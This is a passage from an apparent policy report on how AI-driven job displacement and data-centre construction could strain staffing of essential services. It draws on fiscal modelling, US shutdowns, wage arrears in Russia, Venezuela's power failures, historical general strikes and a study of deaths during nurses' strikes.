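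Scotty Wristen, who runs a small electrical firm in Abilene, Texas, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that he could afford $20 an hour, while the data centre outside the city paid $35 plus overtime and living expenses. Five of his workers left, including some he had trained and employed for years. He now hires teenagers straight from school and puts up with four or five months of costly mistakes while they learn.

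Average pay has risen much less than that. Rochas reports in *Data Center Rush Worsens Shortages of Power, Grid Workers* that production workers in US construction earned $38.73 an hour in April 2026, up 4.8% from a year earlier. That increase exceeds the 3% rise for all workers in the year to November, but a utility could match it without a special price increase. The 75% gap in Abilene probably reflects a very large project in a small city.

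Forecasts of the shortage vary a good deal. Goldman Sachs Alternatives, which manages infrastructure and other investments, expects the power industry to need about 760,000 more workers by 2030, according to *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can’t be vibe-coded away* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Of these, 207,000 would be transmission and distribution specialists, who need three to four years of training. Rochas cites an earlier forecast from the same bank with the same 207,000 specialists but only 300,000 other workers. The specialists matter most for staffing because they would have to start training by about 2027 to be fully trained by 2030.

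The competition may also ease without any change in policy. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution told the Tribune that data centres need a very large workforce during construction and a smaller, more specialised one afterwards. Wristen's electricians might want their old jobs back once construction ends. A utility that lost plant operators to a data centre would be less likely to get them back, because the data centre needs operators for as long as it runs.

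### Late buildings and lost services

Nearly all the harm on record so far is construction delays. Gene Lantrip, a builder in Abilene, said houses took two months longer to finish than before the data centres came. That delay inconveniences buyers but does not leave anyone without water or electricity. Rochas reports that power developers also expect longer construction times where skilled workers are scarce.

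There is much less evidence of lost service. In 2024, 59% of American utility employers reported difficulty hiring line workers, according to Rochas, but they may still have filled every post by taking a few extra weeks or raising pay. None of these accounts describes a blackout, a closed hospital ward or an unanswered emergency call caused by losing staff to a data centre.

A utility could lose line workers without customers noticing until a storm, because on ordinary days those workers handle new connections and maintenance. If 100 crews take five days to restore power after a storm, 85 crews of the same skill take nearly six.

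The best check would be to compare how long customers go without power each year in districts near large data centre projects with the figure for similar districts far from them, before and after construction began. The comparison would also need staffing records, because data centres add load to the grid, and that alone could cause faults.

Late construction could eventually affect electricity service if demand grows faster than supply. Goldman expects data centres to be 45 gigawatts short of the power they need by 2028. Households would share that shortage if grid operators connected data centres before having enough power to supply them.

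States can bring in electricians from elsewhere, but that does not increase the total number of electricians. Since November 2025, Texas has made it easier for electricians licensed in Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there. This saves experienced electricians from repeating their exams and may well help Texas. But if a maintenance electrician leaves an Iowa hospital to fill a job in Texas, the hospital then has a vacancy.

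### From lost payrolls to public budgets

Public employers may run short of money even while the economy booms. Suppose a company uses software to replace an unmarried worker earning $80,000 a year. The federal government loses about $12,000 in payroll taxes, part of which pays for older people's hospital care, and roughly $9,000 in income tax. If the whole $80,000 becomes profit, taxed at 15%, the government gets back $12,000 of the roughly $21,000 it lost.

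The 15% comes from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The paper starts with the Congressional Budget Office's figure for the richest fifth of American households, who paid an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax in 2022. Capital income is taxed more lightly, partly because shareholders can delay selling their shares and because new equipment gets generous tax treatment. After also allowing for evasion, Dynan and colleagues arrive at 15% for the capital income that AI would generate.

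Even so, the results for the federal budget are fairly reassuring. In the harshest scenario, AI gradually raises unemployment by 2 percentage points and lowers labour force participation by 4 points over 30 years, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. Federal debt still rises from 101% of GDP to about 126%, but it would otherwise reach 175%. The difference arises because AI makes the economy about 35% larger. If workers in the richest fifth shared the extra income, more of it would be taxed at the higher rate, and debt would end up 94 points below the 175% baseline instead of 49.

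So if output grows enough, taxes on profits could more than make up for lost taxes on wages. Higher rates would raise more revenue, but Dynan and colleagues warn that they would also discourage investment and could push capital abroad unless other countries acted too.

Much of the projected improvement depends on government spending growing more slowly than the economy, which would itself cause staffing trouble. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, where nobody loses a job, debt ends up 39 points lower, and slower spending growth accounts for 30 of those points. The spending that Congress sets each year, which covers defence, transport and many other services, falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let this happen, and they note, as Baumol did, that existing services often cost more as wages rise elsewhere. If agencies did keep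 to the projected budgets, many could not match outside pay, and part of the saving would come from unfilled jobs.

Dynan and colleagues do not model state and local governments, though they point out that fiscal rules keep these governments' operating budgets close to balance. When tax revenue falls, the federal government can borrow to pay its staff, but a state or city soon has to raise taxes, use its savings or cut spending.

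Suppose a city has a budget of $100 million and spends $70 million of it on 700 staff. If revenue falls by 8% and the city makes the whole cut in staffing, it must lose 80 people, or 11% of its workforce. Under a hiring freeze, which seems gentler than layoffs, the city doesn't choose which posts become empty. The people most likely to leave are those with the best offers elsewhere, so the waterworks could lose its electricians while the payroll office stays fully staffed.

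How quickly revenue falls would depend on which taxes a local government collects. Income and sales taxes respond within months when people lose their jobs. Property taxes, which many cities rely on, usually respond more slowly because officials revalue homes only from time to time. Public utilities depend mainly on customers' bills and would lose money when households stopped paying. Dynan and colleagues expect large job losses to leave many people without employer-sponsored health insurance, so hospitals would treat more patients who could not pay.

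The new profits may also arise outside the places that lose tax revenue. If an insurer in Ohio replaces its claims staff with software from a company in California, Ohio loses income and sales taxes, while some of the profit goes to shareholders all over the world. The federal government could tax that profit and send money to Ohio, but Congress would have to pass a law, and a slow transition would give it time to do so. Dynan and colleagues assume that jobs disappear at a moderate pace, but a city facing the same losses within three years might cut fire crews before any new money arrived.

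### The layoff trap

Layoffs also reduce what people can spend, which could lower profits and the tax revenue from them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which companies automate too many jobs even though they all foresee the damage.

For example, if ten identical companies each pay workers $100 a day and AI can do a worker's job for $30, replacing one worker saves $70 a day. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income from a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the ten companies' products, so together the companies lose $35 in sales. The company that replaced the worker loses only a tenth of that, $3.50, and its rivals lose the rest.

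Each job also costs something to automate, and some jobs cost more than others. A company acting alone goes on automating until that cost reaches $66.50 a day, the saving minus its own lost sales. All ten would earn more if they stopped at $35. In the model they automate 1.9 times as many jobs as would be best for their own profits:

jobs automated by each company = (saving − lost sales ÷ number of companies) ÷ rate at which automation gets harder

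jobs that would maximise joint profits = (saving − lost sales) ÷ rate at which automation gets harder

With these numbers, the ten companies make only about a fifth of the extra profit they could have made by holding back. With a very large number of competitors, the extra profit disappears. A tax on profits cannot replace lost payroll taxes if the companies have competed those profits away.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that a tax on profits would not stop the over-automation. It takes the same share of profit whatever a company decides, so it doesn't change which decision is most profitable. In their model, only a tax on each automated job would work, set at the $31.50 in sales that rivals lose. A profits tax could still pay for public staff, such as hospital workers, if companies had profits to tax, even though it would not slow layoffs.

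The model is a warning about incentives, not a forecast. It has no government budget, its numbers are illustrative, and in its basic version owners spend none of their profits on the products and wages cannot fall. When the researchers relax these last two assumptions, the problem shrinks or starts later but does not go away. Dynan and colleagues, by contrast, assume that investment makes up for the lost labour and output keeps growing. They mention that demand could fall short if income moves to rich people who save much of it, but do not pursue the point. How much revenue a profits tax could raise would depend largely on which account is closer to the truth.

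### American staff who worked without pay

US government shutdowns show what essential staff do when their pay stops. A shutdown begins when Congress fails to approve money for federal agencies. Essential staff must then keep working, and a law passed in January 2019 guarantees their pay once the shutdown ends. The government still has money during a shutdown, so staff face a less severe test than they would in a real collapse in revenue.

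| Shutdown | Length | Who worked without pay | Effect on air travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 to January 2019 | 35 days | Air traffic controllers and airport screeners | Screener absence reached about 10%; flights into one New York airport briefly stopped |
| October to November 2025 | 43 days | Controllers and screeners | Flights into 40 large airports cut by 6% |
| February to April 2026 | 76 days (screeners' pay resumed after about six weeks) | Screeners | Screener absence reached almost 12%; waits of more than four hours |

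In January 2019, the absence of about ten air traffic controllers at two control centres briefly halted flights into New York's LaGuardia airport. The US government shutdown ended that day. Thousands of security screeners had also been absent, but this disrupted airlines less because an airport can run fewer checkpoints with longer queues, while a control centre needs its minimum crew.

The same difference appeared in 2025. Ha McNeill, the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, told Congress that screening had run smoothly through the 43-day shutdown (McNeill (2026), in *Oversight Hearing*), but air traffic control did not run smoothly. The Independent reported that many controllers took second jobs, which reduced staffing further. In the first week, before controllers had missed a paycheck, the transport secretary said more of them were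 calling in sick, according to CNN reports quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *One Week In, Democrats’ Government Shutdown Is Increasingly Impacting Air Travel* (2025). The page is partisan, but if the secretary was right, some controllers called in sick because they expected to miss pay or were angry about it, before they were short of cash.

The 2026 shutdown was close to a natural experiment. Congress had already funded the Department of Transportation, so air traffic controllers were paid as usual while screeners at the same airports were not (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). This time the disruption was at the checkpoints. McNeill's *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps* (2026) reports that screener absences rose from 4% before the shutdown to 11%, and passed 40% and even 50% at some airports. On March 23, more than 3,450 screeners called out, according to the Washington Examiner's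 *Over 400 TSA officers have quit since beginning of shutdown, DHS says* (2026).

The Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) reported McNeill's warning that some airports might have to close. The government sent immigration agents to help, but they had no training in screening and did not shorten the queues. Freking, Mascaro and Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Trump signs order to pay TSA workers after House GOP rejects deal* that the president ordered the department on March 27 to pay screeners, although the shutdown had not ended.

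Not every airport suffered. KSL's *Salt Lake airport bucked national trend during TSA funding lapse* reports that officials there credited newer equipment and help for unpaid staff with keeping lines moving. Nationally, about nine in ten screeners still came to work at the worst point, but as with the COVID absences at airlines, service was close to failing in a few places.

### How many screeners resigned

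The shutdown may explain only about 220 screener resignations, less than half a per cent of a workforce of about 50,000. About 1,110 screeners left in October and November 2025, which McNeill described as 25% more than in the same months of 2024, so roughly 890 would have left in an ordinary autumn. Many of those who left told the agency that missed pay and uncertainty were the reason.

More than 1,110 screeners quit between February 14 and late April 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Democrats’ Obstruction of DHS Funding Has Long-Lasting Consequences* (2026). That total is almost the same as in the autumn, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up. At the autumn 2024 pace, about 1,050 would have left over those 72 days anyway. The comparison is rough, because the autumn figures may include retirements and dismissals as well as resignations, and people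 may leave at different rates in spring.

About 12 screeners a day left up to March 24, and about 19 a day left over the next five weeks, even though pay resumed on March 30. People need time to find another job, and some may have waited for their back pay before resigning. An employer that counts departures only up to the day pay resumes could miss more than half of them.

Replacing even a small number of extra screeners who resign takes months, because new screeners need four to six months of training. McNeill told Congress that anyone hired after the shutdown would not be ready until after the football World Cup, which began in June. The Durango Herald (2026) reported that interest from potential recruits also fell sharply.

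A lack of money can leave other services short of staff too. The Coast Guard closed the centre that issues the credentials American merchant sailors need. Admiral Thomas Allan, in testimony published with McNeill's, said that more than 15,000 applications were waiting and that the backlog was growing by about 350 a day. The Coast Guard also could not pay suppliers, and Allan feared that some would refuse to deliver fuel, which might have kept fully crewed ships in port.

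The next test could come after December 11, 2026, when federal funding runs out unless Congress acts, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. Airline chiefs have asked Congress to guarantee pay for air traffic controllers and airport screeners in any future shutdown, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Private screeners, who work at some airports under federal contract, missed no paychecks in 2026, according to HSToday's *TSA Warns Shutdown Has Pushed Agency to “Damage Control Mode”* (2026).

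### Wage arrears in Russia

Russian employers in the 1990s often paid wages months late, and some never paid them in full. By late 1998 about three in five employees were owed wages, typically several months' worth. Teachers, doctors, miners and power workers were among them. Prices rose by 84% that year, so pay that came six months late had lost much of its value.

Most of these people kept working. Some protested without leaving, such as the staff of the Smolensk nuclear power station who marched towards Moscow in 1997 to demand their pay. Many families grew some of their own vegetables. Many employers also provided housing, childcare or food, which workers would have lost by resigning, and anyone who left had less chance of collecting their unpaid wages.

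Workers also have less reason to leave an employer who pays late when other local employers do the same. In *Complementarity and Custom in Wage Contract Violation* (2009), John Earle and Klara Sabirianova Peter used records of Russian workers and firms and found that workers whose wages were late were less likely to quit, work less hard or strike where late payment was common. Each employer in those places could therefore delay wages with less risk of these reactions.

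This makes Russia a poor guide to a local fiscal crisis. If one city stops paying its water engineers, they can leave for a nearby city that still pays.

### Venezuela's electricity company

Many Venezuelan power workers emigrated as very high inflation destroyed the value of their wages. The government had taken over the country's electricity companies in 2007 and merged them into a single firm, Corpoelec. By early 2019, the national minimum wage was worth only a few dollars a month, and more than three million people had left the country. Union leaders estimated that around 25,000 of them were power workers, including engineers and technicians who could earn far more abroad. The number is only a rough guide because the unions were in dispute with the government.

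In March 2019, a failure on the main transmission lines from the Guri hydroelectric dam cut off power to most of Venezuela for days. Hospitals lost power, and many homes lost water because the pumps stopped. The government blamed sabotage, while independent engineers blamed a fire in uncleared vegetation under the lines. Operators tried and failed several times to restart the grid. To restart a grid, operators must reconnect power stations and customers gradually, keeping supply and demand balanced. It is one of the jobs for which experienced operators are hardest to replace.

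Corpoelec is the clearest of these cases in which an essential service failed after skilled staff left, but it is unclear how much of the failure was due to staffing, because the lack of money that drove engineers away had also worn out the equipment. The company had neglected maintenance for years, lacked spare parts and fuel, and kept its prices far below its costs.

### Why some stay without pay

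American screeners' missed pay was delayed, but they would eventually receive it. Suppose a screener who takes home $800 a week goes unpaid for six weeks and later receives the full $4,800. Someone who could borrow the money as needed at 25% annual interest would lose only about $70. But many screeners could not get a loan, according to McNeill, and some slept in their cars at the airport to save petrol. If petrol and childcare cost $60 a day, working an unpaid shift leaves a screener with $60 less that week, even if the back pay is certain. A screener can avoid that expense and keep the job by staying at home or doing a day's work elsewhere for cash. This would explain why absence rose so much more than resignations.

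Whether people stay also depends on what they would give up by leaving. An air traffic controller has spent years learning a skill that few US employers other than the federal government pay for, and would lose a good salary and pension. An airport screener can more easily find similar pay elsewhere. Neither can legally strike, and controllers know that the government dismissed more than 11,000 of their predecessors for doing so in 1981. Some people also stay out of duty to passengers or colleagues, although these cases don't show how many.

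A city that lost its tax base to AI could not guarantee back pay, so its staff would have less reason to wait for their pay than American screeners did. Many office workers might stay anyway, as Russians did, because other employers would be cutting the same jobs. Electricians and line workers, like the Venezuelan engineers, would have better-paid work available, in their case at data centres, and the city could lose them within weeks of the first missed payday.

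## What general strikes and key-worker strikes show

Staff may also stop work together in a strike, intending to return once an employer or a government meets a demand. Strikers usually keep their jobs, so a strike is closer to absence than to attrition, but it can remove a far larger share of a crew than any virus. If all 12 operators in the earlier control room belong to a union that strikes, nobody is left to run it, and adding a thirteenth union member to the crew would not help.

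During a strike, an essential service can continue only with people who are not on strike, such as managers, soldiers and volunteers, or with strikers who agree to stay at work. Four general strikes, in which workers from many industries stopped at once, had very different effects on essential services.

| Strike | Who stopped | Which services failed, and how fast | Substitutes | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
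| Seattle, February 1919 | 65,000 workers | Trams and most businesses, on the first day | Strikers' kitchens, milk stations and exempted crews | Strikers went back after five days without a pay deal |
| Germany, March 1920 | Up to 12 million workers | Gas, water and electricity in Berlin, within days | Very few | The military coup they opposed collapsed |
| Britain, May 1926 | More than 1.5 million workers, besides the miners | Trains, trams and newspapers, on the first day | Stocks, lorries, naval crews and volunteers | Union leaders gave in after nine days |
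| Northern Ireland, May 1974 | Power workers, then much of the workforce | Electricity, from the first morning | Strikers' permits, and soldiers at petrol stations | The regional government fell after two weeks |

### Exemptions in Seattle

Seattle's unions stopped work to support 35,000 shipyard workers already on strike for higher pay. A committee of delegates from the striking unions decided which work could continue. Firefighters stayed on duty, laundries washed hospital linen, and drivers with signs on their vehicles collected refuse that would have endangered health. In general the committee allowed work if stopping it would put lives at risk, which is close to the test the ILO applies to strike bans today.

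The strikers also ran some services themselves. Milk drivers set up 35 neighbourhood milk stations, and slides from the University of Washington describe 21 dining halls that served 20,000 to 30,000 meals a day. Seattle had about 315,000 people, so that was at most one meal a day for one person in ten. Most households must have lived on what they had at home or could still buy, which would have been much harder if the strike had lasted five weeks instead of five days.

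The best-known account of the strike may be too flattering, because the journalist Anna Louise Strong wrote it with members of the strike committee, according to the University of Washington. But the general commanding the troops in the city also said he had never seen a place so quiet, and police made no arrests connected with the strike. By contrast, when Boston's police struck that September, the city had several nights of disorder before the State Guard and volunteers regained control.

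Seattle's mayor brought in 950 sailors and marines and recruited 2,400 special deputies, mostly students, but they did not replace the strikers. National union leaders pressed the strikers to stop, and the strike committee admitted that it had become hard to live in a city so tightly closed. The strikers went back to work although the shipyard workers had won nothing.

### Berlin without gas, water or power

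On March 13, 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, chancellor. The elected government fled, and its Social Democratic ministers called a general strike. The strike began in Berlin the next day and had spread across Germany by March 15. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, no newspapers appeared, and army units in the city could communicate only by courier. Kapp's government threatened strikers with the death penalty, but they kept striking, and the coup collapsed on March 17.

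Germany had founded a corps of volunteer technicians in 1919 to run utilities during strikes, but Berlin still lost its utilities in the general strike against the Kapp coup. The strike was probably not the only reason the coup failed, since most civil servants refused to cooperate with Kapp and army commanders deserted the general who led the coup.

The unions also kept the strike going for several days after it had achieved its purpose, to win concessions from the restored government. In the Ruhr, the country's main industrial region, the strike grew into an armed uprising that government troops put down in early April. Some strikers may therefore want something else once a government has met their original demand.

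### Britain's nine months of preparation

The British government had much more time to prepare. In July 1925 it averted a coal strike by subsidising miners' wages for nine months, and used those months to build up an emergency supply organisation. Officials divided the country into districts, arranged for lorries and fuel, and stocked coal. A private body began registering volunteers.

When the subsidy ended, mine owners locked out more than a million miners who refused lower pay. On the night of May 3, 1926, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, called transport workers, printers and others out on strike in support of the miners. Volunteers drove lorries and buses, soldiers escorted food from the London docks, and naval crews helped run power stations.

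Railways were much harder to replace. Volunteers could run some passenger trains, but goods traffic stayed at a small fraction of normal, and a collision in Edinburgh killed three people. Lorries could carry enough food for nine days, but they could not have supplied all of British industry with coal for long.

The volunteers' success was also partly due to the unions. The TUC did not want to interrupt food supplies and had told health and sanitation workers to stay at work, so the government never had to replace hospital nurses. On May 12 the TUC ended the strike without any guarantee for the miners, most of whom stayed out until the autumn.

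### The power workers of Northern Ireland

In May 1974 the Ulster Workers' Council called a strike to bring down Northern Ireland's new government, in which unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, shared power with Irish nationalists. Many people went to work on the first morning, May 15. But The Irish News reports that four-hour power cuts began at 7am and that several large factories had closed by lunchtime for lack of electricity. The power workers' strike had closed workplaces whose own staff had not joined it.

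Many others closed out of fear. Armed loyalist groups, which backed the strike, blocked roads and threatened people who worked. Gunmen killed two Catholic brothers at their pub during a series of attacks on pubs that had stayed open. The number of people who stayed home was therefore a poor measure of support for the strike.

Within about a week, electricity generation fell to a third of its normal level. The UWC published a list of essential services, including hospitals, water, sewage and bakeries, and issued passes to people who needed to travel. The electricity service avoided a complete shutdown of Ballylumford, the largest power station, only by agreement with the strikers. Ministers learned that the army could not run the power stations alone.

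Soldiers took over more than 20 petrol stations on May 27. *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), an account by the socialist group Workers' Liberty, says that technical problems at the refineries caused the soldiers to move less oil in the first few hours than the strikers' own scheme had. In response to the takeover, the UWC stopped supervising essential services. Ballylumford's manual workers walked out, leaving the plant to its technical staff. The head of the power-sharing government resigned the next day.

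Workers' Liberty also reports that the strikers wanted the grid to run at such a low level that it risked a fault. A grid with few generators running is less able to cope with losing one. Losing one of ten equal generators removes 10% of the supply, but losing one of three removes a third, and the other two may be unable to make up the difference before the whole system fails.

A closely comparable strike followed three years later. Unionist leaders called it to demand tougher security measures and a return to majority rule, as Lynn and Melaugh describe in *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)*. Strikers closed the port of Larne for over a week, and loyalists again used roadblocks and violence. But the Ballylumford workers, who controlled about two-thirds of Northern Ireland's power supply, repeatedly refused to join. Electricity stayed on, most factories kept working, and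 the organisers gave up after 11 days.

Factors other than the power workers may also explain why the two strikes ended differently. In 1977 the largest unionist party opposed the strike, fewer Protestants feared that Britain was about to withdraw, and the government was better prepared. The Ballylumford workers had also said beforehand that they would stop only if the strike had clear support across industry, so their refusal was partly a result of the strike's weakness as well as a cause of it. Even so, the British defence secretary warned that the army might be unable to maintain essential services, despite the arrival of 1,200 extra soldiers.

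### The controllers who never came back

On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay, a shorter work week and earlier retirement. Federal employees had no right to strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed the more than 11,000 who did not.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, kept the system going with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers. Many worked far longer weeks than usual. The agency made airlines cancel up to half their peak-hour flights at the busiest airports, restricted private flying and held aircraft on the ground until controllers could handle them. About 80% of flights were soon operating. Federal investigators judged the reduced system safe but warned about fatigue.

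The supervisors mattered most because many had been controllers and already knew the work. Spreading flights more evenly over the day also reduced the number of controllers needed at the busiest times.

Rebuilding the workforce took far longer than restoring flights. Tens of thousands of people applied for the jobs, but new controllers needed several years to qualify fully and many failed the training. Staffing took about ten years to return to normal, and the government refused to rehire most of the dismissed controllers until 1993. Hiring so many people of similar age at once also caused a later problem for the FAA, because they began to reach retirement together in the 2000s.

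The government dismissed the strikers, which made their temporary absence permanent. From that point, the case resembles an AI transition in which thousands of specialists leave for good.

### What happened to patients when nurses struck

A service can stay open during a strike and still get worse. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) found that patients admitted to New York hospitals during nurses' strikes were 18.3% more likely to die there than they would have been without a strike. They were also 5.7% more likely to return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

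The study covered 50 strikes at 43 hospitals between 1983 and 2004. Half of them lasted 19 days or less. Comparing hospitals on strike with other hospitals would be misleading if the striking ones were always worse, while comparing one hospital before and during its strike could confuse the strike with a bad flu season. Gruber and Kleiner made both comparisons at once:

death rate on a given day = hospital's usual rate + effects of date and region + effects of patients' age and illness + effect of the strike

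Suppose deaths rise from 1.9% to 2.3% of patients at a striking hospital, and from 1.9% to 2.0% at neighbouring hospitals over the same weeks. The strike's estimated effect is then 0.3 percentage points. The researchers counted only deaths in hospital within ten days of admission.

In the 2010 version of their paper, Gruber and Kleiner estimated that strikes caused 138 deaths among the 38,228 patients admitted during them. The slightly lower estimate in the final version implies about 130 deaths.

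Admissions fell by more than a quarter during the strikes, but patients' recorded age, income and severity of illness hardly changed. This suggests that the result did not arise simply because hospitals admitted only the sickest people. Deaths had not been rising before the strikes, and outcomes at nearby hospitals did not improve, as they would have if healthier patients had gone there instead. Unrecorded differences between patients could still explain part of the result. The study also doesn't show whether some patients would have died soon after leaving hospital anyway.

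Deaths rose mainly among patients whose conditions needed a lot of nursing, which suggests that the absence of nurses contributed to the increase. Patients had about as many procedures as usual and stayed about as long, so the problem seems to have been the quality of their care more than the amount.

Replacement nurses did not solve it. In 13 strikes where news reports showed that the hospital had hired them, admissions barely fell, but the death rate rose by 0.31 percentage points. In the other strikes, admissions fell by more than 55% and the death rate rose by 0.35 points. If a hospital normally admitted 1,000 patients over the length of a strike, these figures imply about three extra deaths with replacements and fewer than two without. (The second figure leaves out anyone harmed by going elsewhere or being treated late.)

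Thirteen strikes are too few to settle the matter, and the hospitals that hired replacements may have differed in other ways. But a qualified nurse who does not know the ward, its equipment or its doctors could plausibly miss things that a regular colleague would notice. A hospital that fills resignations with a succession of temporary nurses might have the same problem, even though its staffing figures would look normal.

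Gruber and Kleiner excluded one hospital because it closed completely during its strike. They also note that unions may improve care over the long run, which their estimate of harm during strikes does not capture.

### Stocks, simple tasks and a few specialists

Stockpiles gave the British government time during the 1926 general strike. A power station with enough coal for 30 days at full output can run for about 60 days at half output. But it cannot stockpile its operators' labour, and households in Belfast had no stored electricity to use when power workers stopped work in 1974.

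Volunteers were most useful for work they could already do or learn within a day. In 1926 that included driving a lorry, unloading food and directing traffic, but not running a busy railway. An untrained person can help by moving sacks of flour, even slowly, but may cause a blackout in a grid control room.

For skilled work, the outcome often depended on a small group of insiders who were not ordinary strikers. Supervisors kept American aircraft flying, and technical staff were the last people left to run Ballylumford. Four managers with current licences, working 12-hour shifts, could run the earlier control room for a week or two.

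Where nobody could replace the strikers, the public depended on exemptions from the strike. Committees in both Seattle and Northern Ireland granted them, but only the Northern Ireland committee, the Ulster Workers' Council (UWC), effectively controlled the power supply. Its exemptions provided relief but also gave it leverage, because it could withdraw them when soldiers intervened. A strike committee has a reason to keep hospitals open, since deaths would reduce its public support, but it also has a reason to let some hardship continue.

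### Strikes and disputes over AI

Unions in several essential sectors have made automation or AI part of their demands, usually alongside pay. In the biggest recent port dispute, about 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. They returned after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides left automation for later talks. In January 2025 they agreed to keep a ban on fully automated equipment and to link some new semi-automated cranes to extra jobs. The contract runs until September 2030.

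Ports are not on the ILO committee's list of essential services, and the three-day strike was too short to threaten supplies of food or medicine. Still, the dispute was about machines that most of the ports did not yet have. In November 2025 dockworkers' unions from several countries met in Lisbon to plan joint resistance to automation. Joint resistance could make it harder for shipping companies to divert cargo to other ports during a strike.

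In January 2026, nearly 15,000 nurses struck at three private hospital groups in New York City. Staffing, health benefits and protection from violence were central issues, but the nurses' union also sought limits on the use of AI in patient care. The strike lasted at least a month at each group, and the hospitals hired temporary nurses to stay open. The agreements that ended it included safeguards on AI. The strike does not show whether nurses would stay out that long over AI alone.

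In transport, much of the conflict has moved to legislatures. The Teamsters, a union that represents many American drivers, has backed state bills that would require a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks. California's governor vetoed such bills in 2023 and 2024, and the union supported new ones in 2025. In New York, the subway workers' union wanted a law requiring two crew members on most trains, but the governor vetoed the bill in December 2025.

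Workers who expect a machine to replace them have a reason to strike early. If a utility plans to automate its control room in three years, the operators can shut the utility down now but may not be able to afterwards. A pay rise would be of limited use to them, so they are more likely to ask for guaranteed jobs, a slower timetable or money to retire on.

Employers have met demands like these before. In 1960 dockworkers on the American West Coast accepted new machinery in return for an employer-paid fund that financed early retirement and guaranteed earnings. A single hospital or utility could make a similar bargain about its own machines, but it could not settle a general strike over how a government shares the gains from AI. The German and Ulster strikes were also political, and the companies whose workers stopped work could not end them.

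### Workers who drift away

When staff resign one at a time, no committee decides who should stay. Seattle's strikers could send laundry workers back to wash hospital linen. If those workers had left separately for better jobs, nobody would have checked whether the hospital still had clean sheets. Resignations could also remove the few specialists a service depends on while barely changing its total headcount.

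Workers who have left their jobs, unlike strikers, have no common demand. An employer can end a strike by settling with one union, and everyone may be back the next morning. But an operator who has retired and another who has moved to a data centre want different things, so the employer has to persuade each of them separately, and some may have lost their licences by then.

Strikers also go without pay, which puts pressure on them to return to work even if they lose, as many did in 1919 and 1926. People who have found another job don't face this pressure, and a state income would reduce it for strikers too. Someone with $3,000 in savings and expenses of $700 a week can stay out for about four weeks. If they also received $12,000 a year, roughly $230 a week, they could stay out for more than six.

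In other ways, resignations are easier to manage than strikes. They usually build up slowly, and nobody pickets the gates or threatens the people who stay. During the 1977 strike in Belfast, loyalists shot dead a bus driver for working.

The two problems can also reinforce each other, because each resignation gives the remaining staff more bargaining power. In the control room described earlier, two resignations would be enough to make refusing extra overtime a serious threat, even without a strike.

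## How far displaced workers and machines can fill the gaps

An employer that loses staff to early retirement, data-centre jobs or a strike can try to hire replacements. This should be easier than usual in a fast AI transition, because the technology that unsettles essential staff would also leave many other people looking for work. AI might also do some of the work of the staff who left. If both kinds of help came in time, most shortages would be brief or would never happen.

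### What recessions did for recruitment

American hospitals had been short of nurses for about ten years when a severe recession began in December 2007. Buerhaus, Auerbach and Staiger (2009), in *The Recent Surge In Nurse Employment*, found that the recession had eased the shortage and might soon end it. Hospitals added the equivalent of about 243,000 full-time nurses in 2007 and 2008, the largest two-year increase in four decades. Older nurses put off retirement or came back to work, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2009). About seven in ten nurses were married, and many probably took on more work because their spouse had lost a job or might lose one.

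Some of the nurses that hospitals gained came from other employers. McKnight's, which covers the nursing-home industry, reported that the number of full-time nurses outside hospitals fell by 50,000 in 2008.

From 1973 to 2010, each extra percentage point of unemployment came with about 1.2% more nurses than population and age trends would predict. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment in 2030 is about eight points higher than in late 2026. If the old relationship held for an increase so far outside normal experience, the country would have nearly 10% more nurses, most of them already trained.

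Forecasters expected many of the nurses who came back to work after 2008 to leave again as the economy recovered. Displacement by AI might keep unemployment high for longer, which would delay such departures. But the nurses came back largely because their households needed the money, and a generous state income would weaken that motive.

Recessions can bring better recruits as well as more of them. *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers* (Nagler, Piopiunik and West, 2019) measured how well over 30,000 Florida teachers raised their pupils' test scores. Those who had started teaching in a recession were a tenth of a standard deviation more effective in maths, which would put the average recession recruit ahead of about 54% of other teachers. The gap in reading was half as large. The likely reason is that other careers usually reward able graduates more than teaching does, so more of them apply to schools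 when jobs in those careers are scarce.

Schools could take advantage of this because many applicants were ready to start. Since at least 1987, American colleges have trained about twice as many teachers each year as schools have hired. Florida also lets some graduates without a teaching qualification begin work on a temporary certificate. Nuclear plants cannot similarly let unlicensed graduates operate the controls unsupervised.

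The US military trains most of its recruits from scratch, so it is a better guide to jobs in which few applicants have experience. It particularly wants people with a high-school diploma and an above-average score on its aptitude test. Their share of new recruits rose from 58% in 2007 to 66% in 2009, according to CNA's *Impact of labor market conditions on accession quality*. Warner concludes in *The Effect of the Civilian Economy on Recruiting and Retention* that a 10% fall in the unemployment rate, say from 5% to 4.5%, reduces the number of these recruits by 2% to 4%. The most recent study in that review found a weaker effect. It implies that a rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% would add only about 10% to their number.

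Employers can attract recruits even when unemployment is low, as the US military has: its recruiting has recovered strongly with unemployment at only about 4%. ABC News' *New recruits are joining the military in big numbers* (2026) describes interviews with nearly 40 recruits and prospective recruits, who mostly gave steady pay, education benefits and job training as their reasons. Utilities can offer apprentices much the same things.

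### How long it takes to qualify

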